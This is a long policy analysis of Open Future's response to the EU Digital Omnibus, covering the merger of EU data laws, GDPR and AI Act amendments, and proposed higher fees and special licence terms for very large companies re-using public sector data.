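# Open Future's response to the EU Digital Omnibus

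## The Digital Omnibus and Open Future's starting point

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two draft laws that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU rules on data, privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. One draft amends the AI Act. The other amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and gathers most EU law on non-personal data into a single act. Public debate focused mainly on privacy. Open Future, a European think tank for the digital commons, examined the terms on which companies may re-use the data of public bodies, a part of the package that had attracted far less notice. Four weeks after the proposal, it published *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025), an analysis by its policy director, Paul Keller.

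### What an omnibus is

An EU omnibus is a proposal that amends several existing laws at once. The Commission drafts it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have an equal say over it, as with most EU legislation.

The Commission has used the method heavily since early 2025. According to the Council's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, after reports by Mario Draghi on Europe's competitiveness and Enrico Letta on its single market. Ten omnibus packages followed, on subjects from farming to defence. According to the Commission's announcement, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the digital package is the seventh, and the whole programme aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and 35% for small and medium-sized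 firms, by the end of 2029.

An omnibus moves faster than ordinary legislation partly because the Commission prepares it with less consultation and analysis. For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission published a staff paper on cost savings instead of a full impact assessment, saying the changes were targeted and technical. The Jacques Delors Centre, a policy institute in Berlin, objected in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) that such a procedure suits clarifications but not substantive changes. By that standard, whether the procedure is appropriate depends on how substantive the changes are, which varies a good deal from one part of the package to the next.

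### The data omnibus

The proposal that concerns Open Future is COM(2025) 837, the data omnibus. In the memorandum to its *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission argued that EU data laws had accumulated until they overlapped and their definitions no longer quite matched. It proposes to keep the Data Act of 2023 and move the retained parts of three other laws into it.

The Data Act obliges makers of connected devices to share the data those devices produce with the people who use them. It also makes companies hand data to public bodies in certain cases and helps customers switch between cloud providers. It had applied for barely two months, since 12 September 2025, when the Commission proposed to rebuild it. The three laws that would disappear into it are these:

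- **The Free Flow of Non-Personal Data Regulation (2018)** aimed at a single market for cloud services. The Data Act has already overtaken part of it, and the Commission would keep only the ban on national rules that force data to stay in one country.
- **The Open Data Directive (2019)** sets the rules for re-using public sector information, the data and documents that public bodies hold.
- **The Data Governance Act (2022)** deals with public data that others cannot re-use without restrictions, for example because it contains business secrets. It also regulates data intermediation services, which connect those who hold data with those who want it, and data altruism, the voluntary donation of data for purposes of general interest.

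The move also turns the Open Data Directive's rules into a regulation, which applies directly and in the same words in every member state. Under a directive, member states write their own national rules to meet set goals. The Commission expects the change to make practice more uniform. It says the change leaves national access regimes alone, so each country would still decide which documents the public may see.

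Much of this moves existing rules, but the Commission also rewrote some of them. Companies would have to give data to public bodies only in "public emergencies", a narrower trigger than the present "exceptional need". Firms that hold data would gain stronger grounds to refuse disclosure when trade secrets might leak to third countries, and some customised or smaller cloud services would be exempt from part of the switching rules. Public bodies could charge very large enterprises higher fees and set special conditions for them. These enterprises include the gatekeepers, the very large platform companies designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

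The changes to the GDPR aim instead to make it easier to use data about people, including for AI. The most far-reaching one concerns the definition of personal data, which currently covers information about an identifiable person. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, describes three sentences that the Commission would add to this definition in Article 4(1). They would make the definition depend on who holds the data. Information would count as personal data for an organisation only if that organisation has means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could identify them.

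A hospital pseudonymises patient records when it replaces names with codes and keeps the key. If it sends the coded records to a software company, they remain personal data for the hospital. Under the proposed wording, they could fall outside the GDPR for the company if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. The company would then have no GDPR duties to those patients for those records. The Commission presented the change as a clarification in line with recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. A new Article 41a would add a mechanism for updating the rules on pseudonymised data as technology changes.

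The other central change concerns AI training. Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets an organisation process data without asking people first, as long as their rights and interests do not outweigh its own. AI developers already rely on it, with some legal risk. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, a proposed Article 88c would confirm that they may do so to train, test and validate AI models. The Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, adds that safeguards would apply and that individuals would keep a right to object. A related exception would cover sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in a training set because removing it would take disproportionate effort.

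In the rest of the privacy chapter, the Commission proposes to define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time, let organisations refuse abusive requests from people to see their own data, and give companies 96 hours to report a data breach. It would also move the cookie rules for personal data from the older ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR, with one-click choices and, later, browser settings that websites must respect. News media would be exempt from following those settings because the Commission wanted to protect their advertising income. Outside privacy law, companies would report cybersecurity incidents through a single entry point instead of filing separate reports under several laws.

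### The AI omnibus and its outcome

The Commission published a companion proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on the same day, and it faced a deadline of 2 August 2026. Most of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which carry its heaviest duties, were due to apply from that date, and the last of the Act's provisions a year later. High-risk systems include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in goods covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as toys or lifts. By late 2025, both the technical standards companies needed to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise them were behind schedule.

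As the law firm CMS explains in *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of the standards or equivalent guidance. Once the Commission had confirmed that these were available, Annex III systems would have six months to comply and Annex I systems twelve. Without that confirmation, the rules would still start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

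Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates and dropped the trigger. Their negotiators reached a political deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which gives companies the longest delay the Commission had offered and fixed dates to plan around.

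On other points, the legislators kept the text closer to the original AI Act than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they judge exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final law keeps the requirement and shortens the form. The Commission also wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a commitment by public authorities to promote such knowledge. Under the final text, companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Parliament and Council also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

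Keller's analysis covers the data omnibus, not the AI omnibus. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, Parliament and Council had not yet begun negotiations on the data omnibus at the end of March 2026.

### Open Future and the Paradox of Open

Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski launched Open Future in March 2021. Keller is its policy director, and a University of Edinburgh event page lists Tarkowski as strategy director. *How Openness Becomes Exclusionary*, a 2022 blog post by an essayist who later debated Keller and Tarkowski's ideas, describes the organisation as a Brussels-based think tank.

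A digital commons usually means a digital resource that many people can use and that a community or institution looks after. Wikipedia is the standard example. Open Future emphasizes looking after the resource. In *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023), it wrote of the need to "harden and protect the information commons against harm and abuses" while staying true to the older ideals of openness. It also applied the idea to government during the Data Act negotiations, when it campaigned for a "European Public Data Commons" that it hoped to build on companies' duty to share data with public bodies.

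The concern with protection goes back to the essay that launched the organisation. Both founders had spent almost twenty years in the open movement, a loose alliance of people who release software, texts, images and data for anyone to use. The movement took shape in the early 2000s around a belief that free sharing would emancipate people. In *The Paradox of Open*, Keller and Tarkowski (2021) argued that this belief was out of date. A few "sharing" platforms had grown so powerful that openness now both challenged and enabled concentrations of power. They still thought openness was useful in particular fields, but no longer thought that it supplied "a more general vision of a more just and egalitarian digital society".

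Suppose, for example, that a national mapping agency publishes detailed terrain data under CC BY, a standard open licence that lets anyone re-use a work if they credit the source. A two-person start-up and a global platform company then have the same legal rights to the data. The start-up has enough money and computing power to process the data for one city and build a flood-warning app. The platform can process data for the whole country, combine it with location data from its users' phones, train models on it in its own data centres and offer the result to hundreds of millions of people. The platform benefits more from the same permission because it has more computing power and capital. It can then invest its gains in more capacity, which makes the next open dataset even more valuable to it. In a 2025 analysis, Keller argues that formally open regimes can favour those with the "scale, infrastructure,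 and capital" to exploit them industrially.

The start-up need not lose anything in absolute terms for this to happen, and it has an app that it could not have built without the data. The paradox concerns its position relative to the platform. Whether this is an objection to openness depends on how much the platform's growing lead harms everyone else, for instance by letting the platform buy or copy the start-up.

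The essay's critics divided more or less on that point. The legal scholar James Boyle opened his reply, *Misunderestimating openness*, with a parody in which disappointed campaigners for free speech notice that the rich own the printing presses and propose "free-ish" speech as the cure. He was warning against remedies that ration a freedom, and implied that a universal freedom can be worth keeping universal even if it serves the powerful best. Balázs Bodó was harsher on the movement itself. In *Beyond the fetish of open* he wrote that its ideals had helped to create the free resources that dominant platforms turned into knowledge, power and capital without having to give anything back. In principle, platforms could be required to contribute without taking away anyone's access.

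The essay did not settle on a remedy. It asked the movement to think about how to "harden its core concepts against abuse", which could mean new licences, new fees, public investment in computing or other measures. Two years later, Open Future reported that the essay's thesis still held and that open activists remained divided over whether and how to address imbalances of power. *Paradoxes of Openness*, a later book chapter on the infrastructure of scholarly publishing, uses the essay's idea to examine what open research becomes when computing capacity is concentrated in few hands.

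The Commission then reached much the same diagnosis in Recital 25 of the data omnibus. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law. In this one, the Commission says that start-ups and smaller firms struggle to re-use public data, while a few very large companies have gained economic power by amassing data and the technology to profit from it. Keller wrote that the recital "almost reads like a restatement, in legislative language" of the Paradox of Open.

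## Open Future's verdict on the data, privacy and AI changes, compared with other views

Paul Keller's December 2025 analysis begins by agreeing with critics that the Omnibus goes well beyond a technical adjustment. On non-personal data, though, Open Future accepted most of the Commission's proposals as "reasonable steps toward the simplification of the legislative framework". Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thought the laws that these changes would repeal had never mattered much. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, saw them as a transfer of power to the companies that hold data.

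### One Data Act instead of four laws

Keller called the merger "fairly radical" but sensible on the surface, because a single text could be clearer and have fewer overlaps. Many shared that view. Martens also favoured consolidation in Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025). In its *Consultation submission* (2026), COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and open licensing, welcomed the aim of streamlining the rules.

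The Open Data Directive and the Data Governance Act can both apply to files held by the same public body. For example, a city transport office may publish its timetables as open data, with re-use governed by the directive, and also hold bus operators' cost figures, which are business secrets whose re-use falls under the act. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus*, an academic analysis, welcomed a single system because scholars had often criticised the unclear boundary between the two laws.

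EDRi wanted to keep the rules for open and protected data separate. Before the proposal appeared, EDRi (2025) told the Commission that a merger could blur the difference between data that are open by default and data that are protected by default. It wanted access to protected data to remain exceptional and to depend on a case-by-case test of necessity. The draft gives this worry some basis. According to MediaLaws, it would require public bodies to allow the re-use of protected data, which is currently optional, without guidance on how to do so in practice. If that is right, the merger would change policy as well as reorganise the existing rules.

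### Company data for public bodies

Chapter V of the Data Act lets public bodies demand data from companies in two cases of "exceptional need". The first is a public emergency, such as a flood or a pandemic. The second is when a public body needs the data for a specific public-interest task that the law assigns to it and cannot get the data another way. Under the second, an environmental agency with a legal duty to monitor air quality might ask a delivery company for data on its vans' journeys.

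The Commission would delete the second route. Under a new Article 15a, the agency could demand the data only to respond to a public emergency or help with recovery from one. Otherwise, it would have to buy the data or hope the company shared it voluntarily.

Keller thought the change improved "definitional clarity" but moved Chapter V even further from the European Public Data Commons that Open Future had sought.

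In *Public data commons*, Tarkowski and Vogelezang (2022) described how such a commons would work. They largely accepted the Commission's plan for emergencies, in which companies hand over data free of charge and the public body deletes it afterwards. For other purposes, a public body would send its request to a national authority. The authority would check whether the request was proportionate and served the public interest and, where relevant, whether the company could anonymise or pseudonymise the data. If the request passed, the company would deliver the data, for compensation, to the European Public Data Commons, which would keep a copy and pass the data on to the public body. Other public bodies, researchers, non-governmental organisations and small firms with public interest goals could then apply to use it.

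Tarkowski and Vogelezang would have restricted access to the Commons to prevent extraction by companies that do not act in the public interest, and they wanted civil society and academics to take part in its decisions. They drew on the academic paper *Embedding European values in data governance* (Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz, 2021), which presented public data commons as the best way to increase data sharing while securing European rights and values.

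The plan's weak point was its central public-interest test. Tarkowski and Vogelezang conceded that the public interest has no single definition, and they left the specifics to democratic deliberation and the later implementation of the law. A company facing such requests would have wanted more detail before accepting the system, as would a lawmaker worried about privacy.

The plan failed in Parliament. According to Open Future's *data act*, a running log of the negotiations, thirty industry organisations asked lawmakers to limit government requests to public emergencies. Parliament's industry committee then adopted a report that combined concerns about business and personal data. In Open Future's *A Data Act, but no Data Commons* (2024), Keller called the finished law a missed opportunity and admitted that Open Future had been unable to fully answer progressive lawmakers' data protection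 concerns. The "exceptional need" standard, which Open Future had considered far too narrow, became law. The Commission now proposes roughly the limit to public emergencies that the industry organisations had requested.

Given that history, the December verdict is mild. One possible reason is that Open Future was already pursuing the idea by other means. In July 2025 it answered a consultation on the Data Union Strategy, the Commission's plan for making more data available, especially for AI. Its *submission to the public consultation on the European Data Union Strategy* proposed a European data commons, a pool of data under collective governance. The pool would be spread over many data spaces, laboratories and collections, and would include open data and data behind access controls. Data would be shared as much as possible, with as many restrictions as necessary. One intended use was training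 public AI models for European languages on material from archives, broadcasters and research institutions. A short notice, Open Future's *Our submission to the European Commission's consultation on the Data Union Strategy* (2025), linked the proposal to the earlier campaign for a Public Data Commons.

By April 2026 the idea had become more concrete. In *Sovereign data commons and public data infrastructure*, Keller and Singh (2026) argued that the EU pays for digitisation projects whose data decay or become inaccessible once the funding ends. Some heritage institutions have given commercial providers preferential or exclusive access to their data in exchange for storage. Keller and Singh therefore called for long-term public storage, with the contributing institutions deciding together on what terms others may use the data.

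This starts from data that public institutions already hold, so little of it depends on Chapter V, and it would not help the environmental agency get the delivery company's data. In the Bruegel analysis, Martens doubted that voluntary schemes could fill such gaps, arguing that companies will probably keep holding back data as long as they can choose whether to join the Commission's data labs and data spaces. He contrasted these schemes with the European Health Data Space, where the law obliges medical providers to share data free of charge.

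EDRi did not accept even that the new rule was clearer. In its April 2026 position paper, *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus*, EDRi warned that governments could interpret "public emergency" broadly, and that the rule could then be useless for ordinary public work and still too permissive in a crisis. EDRi asked for a strict emergency route and a separate route for uses such as environmental monitoring and market surveillance, with precise legal thresholds and independent oversight.

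The second route resembles what Open Future sought in 2022, although EDRi did not propose a central body to keep the data for other users. It is striking that EDRi, a digital rights network, now asks for this route, because data protection concerns did much to defeat the earlier plan.

### Data altruism and data intermediation

Under the Data Governance Act, an organisation that collects donated data, for example for medical research, can register voluntarily to gain official recognition. It then has to meet extensive reporting and transparency duties. The Commission would keep the register but remove those duties.

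A data intermediation service resembles a marketplace. Suppose a cloud company runs an exchange on which factories offer machine data to software developers. The company can see what both sides need, and it may sell products that compete with theirs. The Data Governance Act therefore makes registration compulsory and requires the company to run the exchange through a separate legal entity. The Commission's proposal would make registration voluntary, with fewer duties. The company could then keep the exchange within the same legal entity, provided it was functionally separate from its other services.

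Keller attributed the old rules to the "regulatory exuberance" of Thierry Breton's years as the responsible commissioner. Open Future considers the move from legal to functional separation the most consequential change to the intermediation rules, but still a reasonable one.

EDRi objected that functional separation is harder to audit, and that a dominant platform could become an intermediary and keep its conflicts of interest while the official label gave users false confidence. EDRi wanted registration to remain compulsory and asked for a strict ban on intermediaries using the shared data for their own purposes. It also noted that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping safeguards for transparency and oversight.

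Open Future's own Paradox of Open gives EDRi some support here. A platform with many other businesses gains more from the looser rule than a start-up whose exchange is its only product. Keller did not discuss this. Open Future's verdict is easier to defend for data altruism, where paperwork may be a heavy burden for a small charity and the organisation usually has no competing product to favour.

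### Did the old safeguards work?

How much would be lost depends on whether the old rules did any good, and there is little evidence about that. Martens wrote that the repealed laws have "a rather marginal impact on data markets". EDRi also argued that most data sharing takes place outside the Data Governance Act's mechanisms. Keller cited no evidence on this, and none of the three said how many intermediaries or altruism organisations had registered.

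Lighter duties should attract more organisations if use was low because the duties were too heavy, but they will change little if the organisations lacked money and customers. MediaLaws reports research from a forthcoming paper that supports the second explanation. The research found that a lack of structural support from member states and the Commission had held these organisations back, and it did not identify compulsory registration as a key obstacle.

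That finding weakens the case for voluntary registration. It is less relevant to legal separation, which is a different burden, and it doesn't show whether the safeguards protected the people and companies that did share data. A rule against conflicts of interest can also succeed in ways that usage figures don't capture. If it deterred a platform from running an exchange it would have abused, the only visible result would be one fewer service on the register.

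EDRi added in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) that lawmakers should not simplify untested rules. This argument is strong for Chapter V, which had only just begun to apply when the Commission proposed to cut it. It is weaker for the Data Governance Act, which dates from 2022. EDRi can hardly treat that law as untested while citing evidence that data sharing mostly bypasses it.

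The verdicts also differ because they cover different changes. EDRi's charge of a power shift rests partly on a change Keller did not discuss, which would give manufacturers wider grounds for refusing to share data from connected devices. At present, a manufacturer can refuse if disclosing trade secrets is likely to cause it serious economic damage. The Commission would also let it refuse if there were a high risk that the secrets would reach companies from countries with weaker protection. EDRi feared that manufacturers would use this ground against smaller competitors, such as a repair firm that relies on foreign software. It wanted manufacturers to offer secure access before refusing, and an independent authority to review refusals quickly.

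Martens thought the Data Act was little better than the laws due for repeal, which it would absorb. He agreed that manufacturers have too much control but blamed the original Act. It lets them set the price and conditions for sharing data with third parties, so users who have already paid for a device must pay again to share the data it produces. The Omnibus does not change this.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

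The December analysis contains only one remark on privacy. Keller wrote, without elaborating, that the changes to core concepts of data protection and ePrivacy law "would have far-reaching consequences for the protection of fundamental rights". The analysis does not discuss the AI Act.

Open Future had been more explicit in July 2025, four months before the Commission published its drafts. In its submission on the Data Union Strategy, it saw no need to revise the GDPR, which in its view already allowed AI training on personal data "where lawful and justified". If anything, it considered the large-scale use of public data for training a reason to strengthen the GDPR's protections. By that reasoning, the Commission's later Article 88c, which would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest, looks unnecessary, though Open Future had not seen the article when it wrote the submission.

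Martens called such a confirmation overdue. In the Bruegel analysis, he argued that national data protection authorities had interpreted the GDPR differently, which had delayed several advanced AI models in the EU by nearly a year. Both positions could be correct as descriptions of the law, because the GDPR may permit AI training and still leave a developer unsure what a particular authority will accept. Whether that uncertainty justifies changing the GDPR is a separate question, and better guidance might also reduce it.

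Critics and supporters of the changes also disagree about which companies would benefit, a question close to Open Future's main concern. Martens cited research suggesting that the GDPR has reduced investment in digital services and helped concentrate user data in the largest technology firms. In September 2026, Robin Berjon argued in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the proposed amendments would favour those same firms, because new definitions bring legal uncertainty that a company with a large legal department can handle better than a small one. Berjon also expected the narrower definition of personal data to put large categories of advertising data formally outside the GDPR.

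These arguments are compatible, because large firms can afford both to comply with a complicated law and to litigate over its replacement. Martens and Berjon both welcomed the proposed browser settings for privacy choices.

Open Future's position on the AI Act also dates from July 2025, when it joined EDRi, the European consumer organisation BEUC and others in opposing any "stop the clock" on the Act (Open Future, *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*, 2025). EDRi's copy of the letter (2025) lists 43 organisations and nine individuals. The signatories held industry representatives mainly responsible for the slow work on technical standards, which companies had cited as a reason for delay. They asked for full enforcement, and for an impact assessment and public consultation before any change. The AI omnibus still delayed the high-risk rules.

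Open Future has no known statement on the detailed amendments to either law. It did not sign EDRi's *Reopening the GDPR is a threat to rights, accountability, and the future* (2025) or EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), in which 133 organisations warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. It also did not sign Amnesty International's *Open Letter* (2026), which urged lawmakers to reject the AI omnibus, or Check My Ads' *Open letter to the Council of the European Union* (2026), which defended the GDPR and ePrivacy rules. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since an organisation may put its effort elsewhere. Open Future returned to the Omnibus in July 2026 with *Civil Society Calls on the European Parliament to Protect Open Licenses*, which was again about the re-use of public sector information.

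## Higher fees for the largest companies under the same open licence

Under the Open Data Directive, anyone may re-use most public sector information free of charge. A public body may recover only the marginal costs of copying and delivering the data, anonymising personal details and protecting business secrets. It cannot charge for the cost of producing the data. Some bodies may charge more: those that must earn a substantial part of their own budget, publicly controlled companies, and libraries, museums and archives. Their total income from re-use may not exceed their costs plus a "reasonable return on investment".

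The Commission would keep these rules for ordinary users but allow higher fees and different licence terms for the largest companies. Open Future supported the higher fees but opposed the different licence terms, so its case depends on whether a public body can charge these companies more under the same licence.

### What the Commission proposed

Article 32q(6) of the European Commission's draft would let a public body add the cost of collecting, producing and storing the data, plus a return, to a very large enterprise's bill. The return's share of the total charge could be at most five percentage points above the European Central Bank's fixed interest rate. If that rate were 2%, the return could make up 7% of the charge, so an agency that attributed €930,000 of its costs to one company could charge it €1 million.

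The charge must be proportionate and follow objective criteria, but the Commission did not say how much of the total cost one company may bear. The draft limits total income over an accounting period for bodies that may already charge more than marginal costs. Article 32q(6) has no such limit of its own, so two gatekeepers might each receive a bill for the full cost of the same dataset, unless a court found that disproportionate.

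Article 32r(4) would let public bodies set "special conditions" for re-use by very large enterprises. According to Recital 25, these may concern fees or the purposes of re-use. A mapping agency might, for example, let a gatekeeper use its data in a navigation app but not to train an AI model. In its draft, the Commission also removed the current directive's requirement that member states encourage the use of standard licences, though public bodies would still have to make these licences available.

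The Commission's new definitions cover medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" but not "very large enterprise". Recital 25 describes these companies only in general terms, as a few powerful, data-rich firms that include gatekeepers. Both articles require public bodies to consider a company's economic power or its ability to acquire data, "including in particular" whether it is a gatekeeper, but set no threshold for turnover or staff. A large AI developer that is not a gatekeeper could therefore pay the higher fee in one country and nothing in another, although the Commission wanted a regulation partly to make practice more uniform.

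Elsewhere in the same chapter, the Commission requires charges and licence conditions to be non-discriminatory. It does not explain how the new powers fit with that duty, and a gatekeeper charged a large fee would probably raise this in court.

The Commission keeps a list of "high-value datasets", selected for their benefits to society and the economy. These would remain free for every user, including gatekeepers, with exceptions mainly for cultural institutions and some publicly controlled companies. Arrangements for re-using them would have to be compatible with open standard licences. Publicly funded research data would also remain free.

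### Open Future's case for fees alone

Keller starts from the Paradox of Open and considers it reasonable for public bodies to respond to the largest companies' advantage instead of treating all re-users alike. Open Future considers fees suitable for this because charging is already accepted in open data law and a higher rate for the largest companies would not change access for anyone else.

A public body can charge the largest companies higher fees without changing its licence. Keller concluded that the Commission does not need special licence terms to achieve its stated goal, and that such terms would create legal uncertainty and make datasets harder to combine. He therefore supported Article 32q(6) and opposed Article 32r(4).

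The claim that fees are an "effective instrument" against imbalances of market power is doubtful. The cap depends on the public body's costs, regardless of what the company earns from the data. A fee of €1 million would matter a great deal to a mapping agency, but it would hardly affect a gatekeeper, which could keep using the same data to compete with the same start-ups. Keller gave no estimate of how a fee would change competition.

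Another of his reasons is easier to defend. AI companies' demand for data has strained the servers of the organisations that provide it and raised their operating costs. A fee could make the heaviest users pay part of those costs, even if it did nothing to reduce their power.

### What special licences would do to everyone else

Keller's account of the harm that special terms would cause relied on COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data*, published earlier that month. COMMUNIA accepted that very large companies might reasonably contribute more, but objected to writing the difference into licences because that would break the Open Definition, a widely used standard for what counts as open. Under that definition, "Open means anyone can freely access, use, modify, and share for any purpose", and a licence with separate terms for gatekeepers does not meet the "anyone" requirement.

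The definition matters in practice because large volunteer projects accept only certain licences. Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, accepts material under CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC0. CC BY-SA adds to CC BY a requirement to share adaptations under the same terms, while under CC0 the rights holder gives up all rights. Wikidata, a database that supplies facts to Wikipedia and many other services, accepts only CC0. Neither project could accept data that some companies are not allowed to use freely.

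COMMUNIA also feared a return to incompatible licences. Public bodies in Europe once used many different national licences, often incompatible with Wikimedia's projects, but in recent years more of them have moved to Creative Commons licences. If each body wrote its own terms for very large enterprises, a re-user who wanted to merge two datasets might find no single licence that satisfied the terms of both.

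Suppose, for example, a national mapping agency holds detailed terrain data that are not on the high-value list. It offers the complete file for anyone to download under CC BY and updates it every three months. It also runs a high-volume programming interface (API), through which software can request the latest data automatically. Small users get free access up to a daily limit. Gatekeepers pay €1 million a year for unlimited requests, hourly updates and a guarantee that the service will stay online.

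A volunteer can make a relief map from the terrain data and upload it to Wikimedia Commons. A start-up can merge the same data with another agency's river data and publish the result. The gatekeeper has the same rights over the data, and pays for faster and more reliable delivery.

Suppose the agency instead writes a licence that gives the CC BY permissions to everyone except gatekeepers, which must negotiate a paid contract. This exclusion is aimed at gatekeepers, but it also affects the volunteer and the start-up. The volunteer can no longer upload the map, because Wikimedia Commons accepts only files that everyone, including gatekeepers, may re-use. The start-up can still build its flood-warning app, but if it publishes the merged dataset, it has to attach the agency's exclusion. If it runs the app on a gatekeeper's cloud, it may need a lawyer to work out whether the gatekeeper is re-using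 the data.

### The problem of the free copy

In *Non-CRA* (2025), a message to a mailing list on open source software and regulation, Felix Reda had already raised a problem with the view that fees need no special licences. Reda helped negotiate the Open Data Directive as a member of the European Parliament and later joined GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, which is a gatekeeper. He still called higher fees for the largest companies defensible, but he was concerned about how a public body could collect them.

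CC BY lets anyone who downloads the terrain file pass it on. If a university hosts a copy, the gatekeeper can download it there, credit the agency and pay nothing. A public body that wants to charge for the data itself therefore has to forbid such copying, which an open licence cannot do. Reda concluded that the Commission had written Article 32r(4) to make Article 32q(6) enforceable. If so, the two changes are harder to separate than Keller suggested.

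COMMUNIA's solution is to charge for the service but not for permission to reuse the data, and Open Future bases its own proposals on this approach. The university's copy may be three months old and come with no guarantee, while the gatekeeper pays the agency for hourly updates and a reliable connection. COMMUNIA noted that such charges need no change to the article on standard licences.

The reply works, but it limits how much money a public body can raise. A gatekeeper will pay no more than it would cost to get data of similar quality elsewhere, and CC BY allows a competitor to run a cheaper interface with the same data. A paid feed is worth having for live transport data, which lose their value within minutes, but a copy of a scanned map from 1850 is as useful as the original. Under Article 32q(6), a public body could include production costs in its price, but with an open licence it may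 find no customer willing to pay them.

Federico Leva (2025), replying to Reda on the same list, mentioned that member states could also collect the money through levies outside copyright law. A levy on the company would apply no matter where it got its copy. Leva thought this would be bad for the single market because each country could create its own levy.

Leva also noted that Article 32r(4) does not require the special conditions to be stricter than the ordinary ones. He wrote that public bodies used to eagerly give Google data such as live transport feeds while keeping them closed to others, a practice that open data rules were meant to end. Reda (2025) agreed, giving the example of an agency that publishes data under CC BY-SA but sells a very large enterprise a licence without the attribution and share-alike requirements. Such a deal would go against the purpose stated in Recital 25,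 and the draft bans conditions that restrict competition, but a rival would have to challenge the deal to stop it.

Reda went further and suggested that a very large enterprise might pay a public body to produce new data for it on favourable terms. This reading is less convincing because the chapter covers the re-use of existing data, so "production" costs more naturally mean what the body has already spent.

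His broadest warning was that most public bodies would abandon open licences in the hope of new income, which could end open government data in the EU. That forecast depends on how thousands of offices would use an optional power, and many might find that drafting and enforcing a special licence costs more than it earns. The protection for high-value datasets would also keep some data open. Still, shared projects would suffer well before most public bodies had switched, because a single restricted dataset can prevent the open publication of everything merged with it.

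### The model for museums and archives

Keller had already worked out a version of paid service for the cultural heritage sector in *Publishing cultural heritage in the age of AI*. He wrote this discussion paper for the Europeana Foundation, which promotes access to Europe's digitised heritage. Open Future published it on 3 December 2025, two weeks before his analysis of the Omnibus.

Museums and archives built their websites for people who look at one item at a time. AI developers want whole collections, and their automated programs can overload a site. Copyright gives the institutions little control, because many digitised works are in the public domain and for most of the others the right to refuse AI training belongs to the rightsholders. An institution may hold a separate EU right in its database, but Keller advised against using it to restrict works that belong to the public. He looked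 instead at how institutions deliver the data, and proposed stricter terms as the volume grows:

| Form of access | Proposed terms | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Individual items | Open to everyone, with basic protection against abuse | Viewing or downloading one photograph |
| API | The same published rules for everyone, with access keys and volume limits | An AI assistant that looks up items as it answers |
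| Bulk files | Conditional access, with possible payment for large or commercial uses | Training an AI model on a whole collection |

One of his models was Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that use Wikipedia and its sister projects on a large scale. The Wikimedia Foundation describes the service's principle as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". In the 2024–25 financial year, the service made a net contribution to the foundation's budget for the first time.

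Another was the Institutional Data Initiative, which offers 983,000 public-domain books in bulk for non-commercial use and asks companies to negotiate terms for anything else. This example fits less well with Open Future's position on the Omnibus, because a ban on commercial use fails the Open Definition just as an exclusion of gatekeepers does. In a footnote, Keller also defended rules that forbid recipients of bulk files from passing them on. Such a rule closes the gap that Reda identified, but it restricts what people may do with the data, which an open licence would not.

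Keller argued that the same works remain open as individual items, so the rule protects only the bulk service. Article 32r(4), by contrast, would let a public body restrict the data in every form. Even so, "the same open licence for everyone" describes Open Future's view of government data better than its plan for bulk access to heritage collections.

The paper acknowledged that the model breaks with the practice of giving everyone free access to public-domain works on equal terms. The model also depends on untested assumptions. Institutions would have to steer large users away from the free pages, by technical barriers or by making the paid service more attractive, and the paper said current blocking tools have not been proven effective. Institutions would probably also need to pool their collections to offer something AI companies would pay for.

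### Control or reciprocity

Dave Hansen criticised this approach in Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026). He accepted that both sides wanted to protect access to knowledge, but thought new conditions on AI use were more likely to undermine it. He also warned libraries against becoming gatekeepers. His main example was a University of Virginia protocol that allowed an archive to demand that a finished AI model be withdrawn. Hansen argued that no developer could meet all the protocol's conditions, so they amounted to a refusal.

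Farzaneh Badii objected to conditional access itself, calling it a form of control. In her essay *No One Should Control The Internet After AI*, she imagined Marwa, a researcher with little money who is building an AI application. Logins, contracts and eligibility checks would stop Marwa long before they hindered a large company. Badii preferred traffic limits that apply to everyone, whatever they want the data for.

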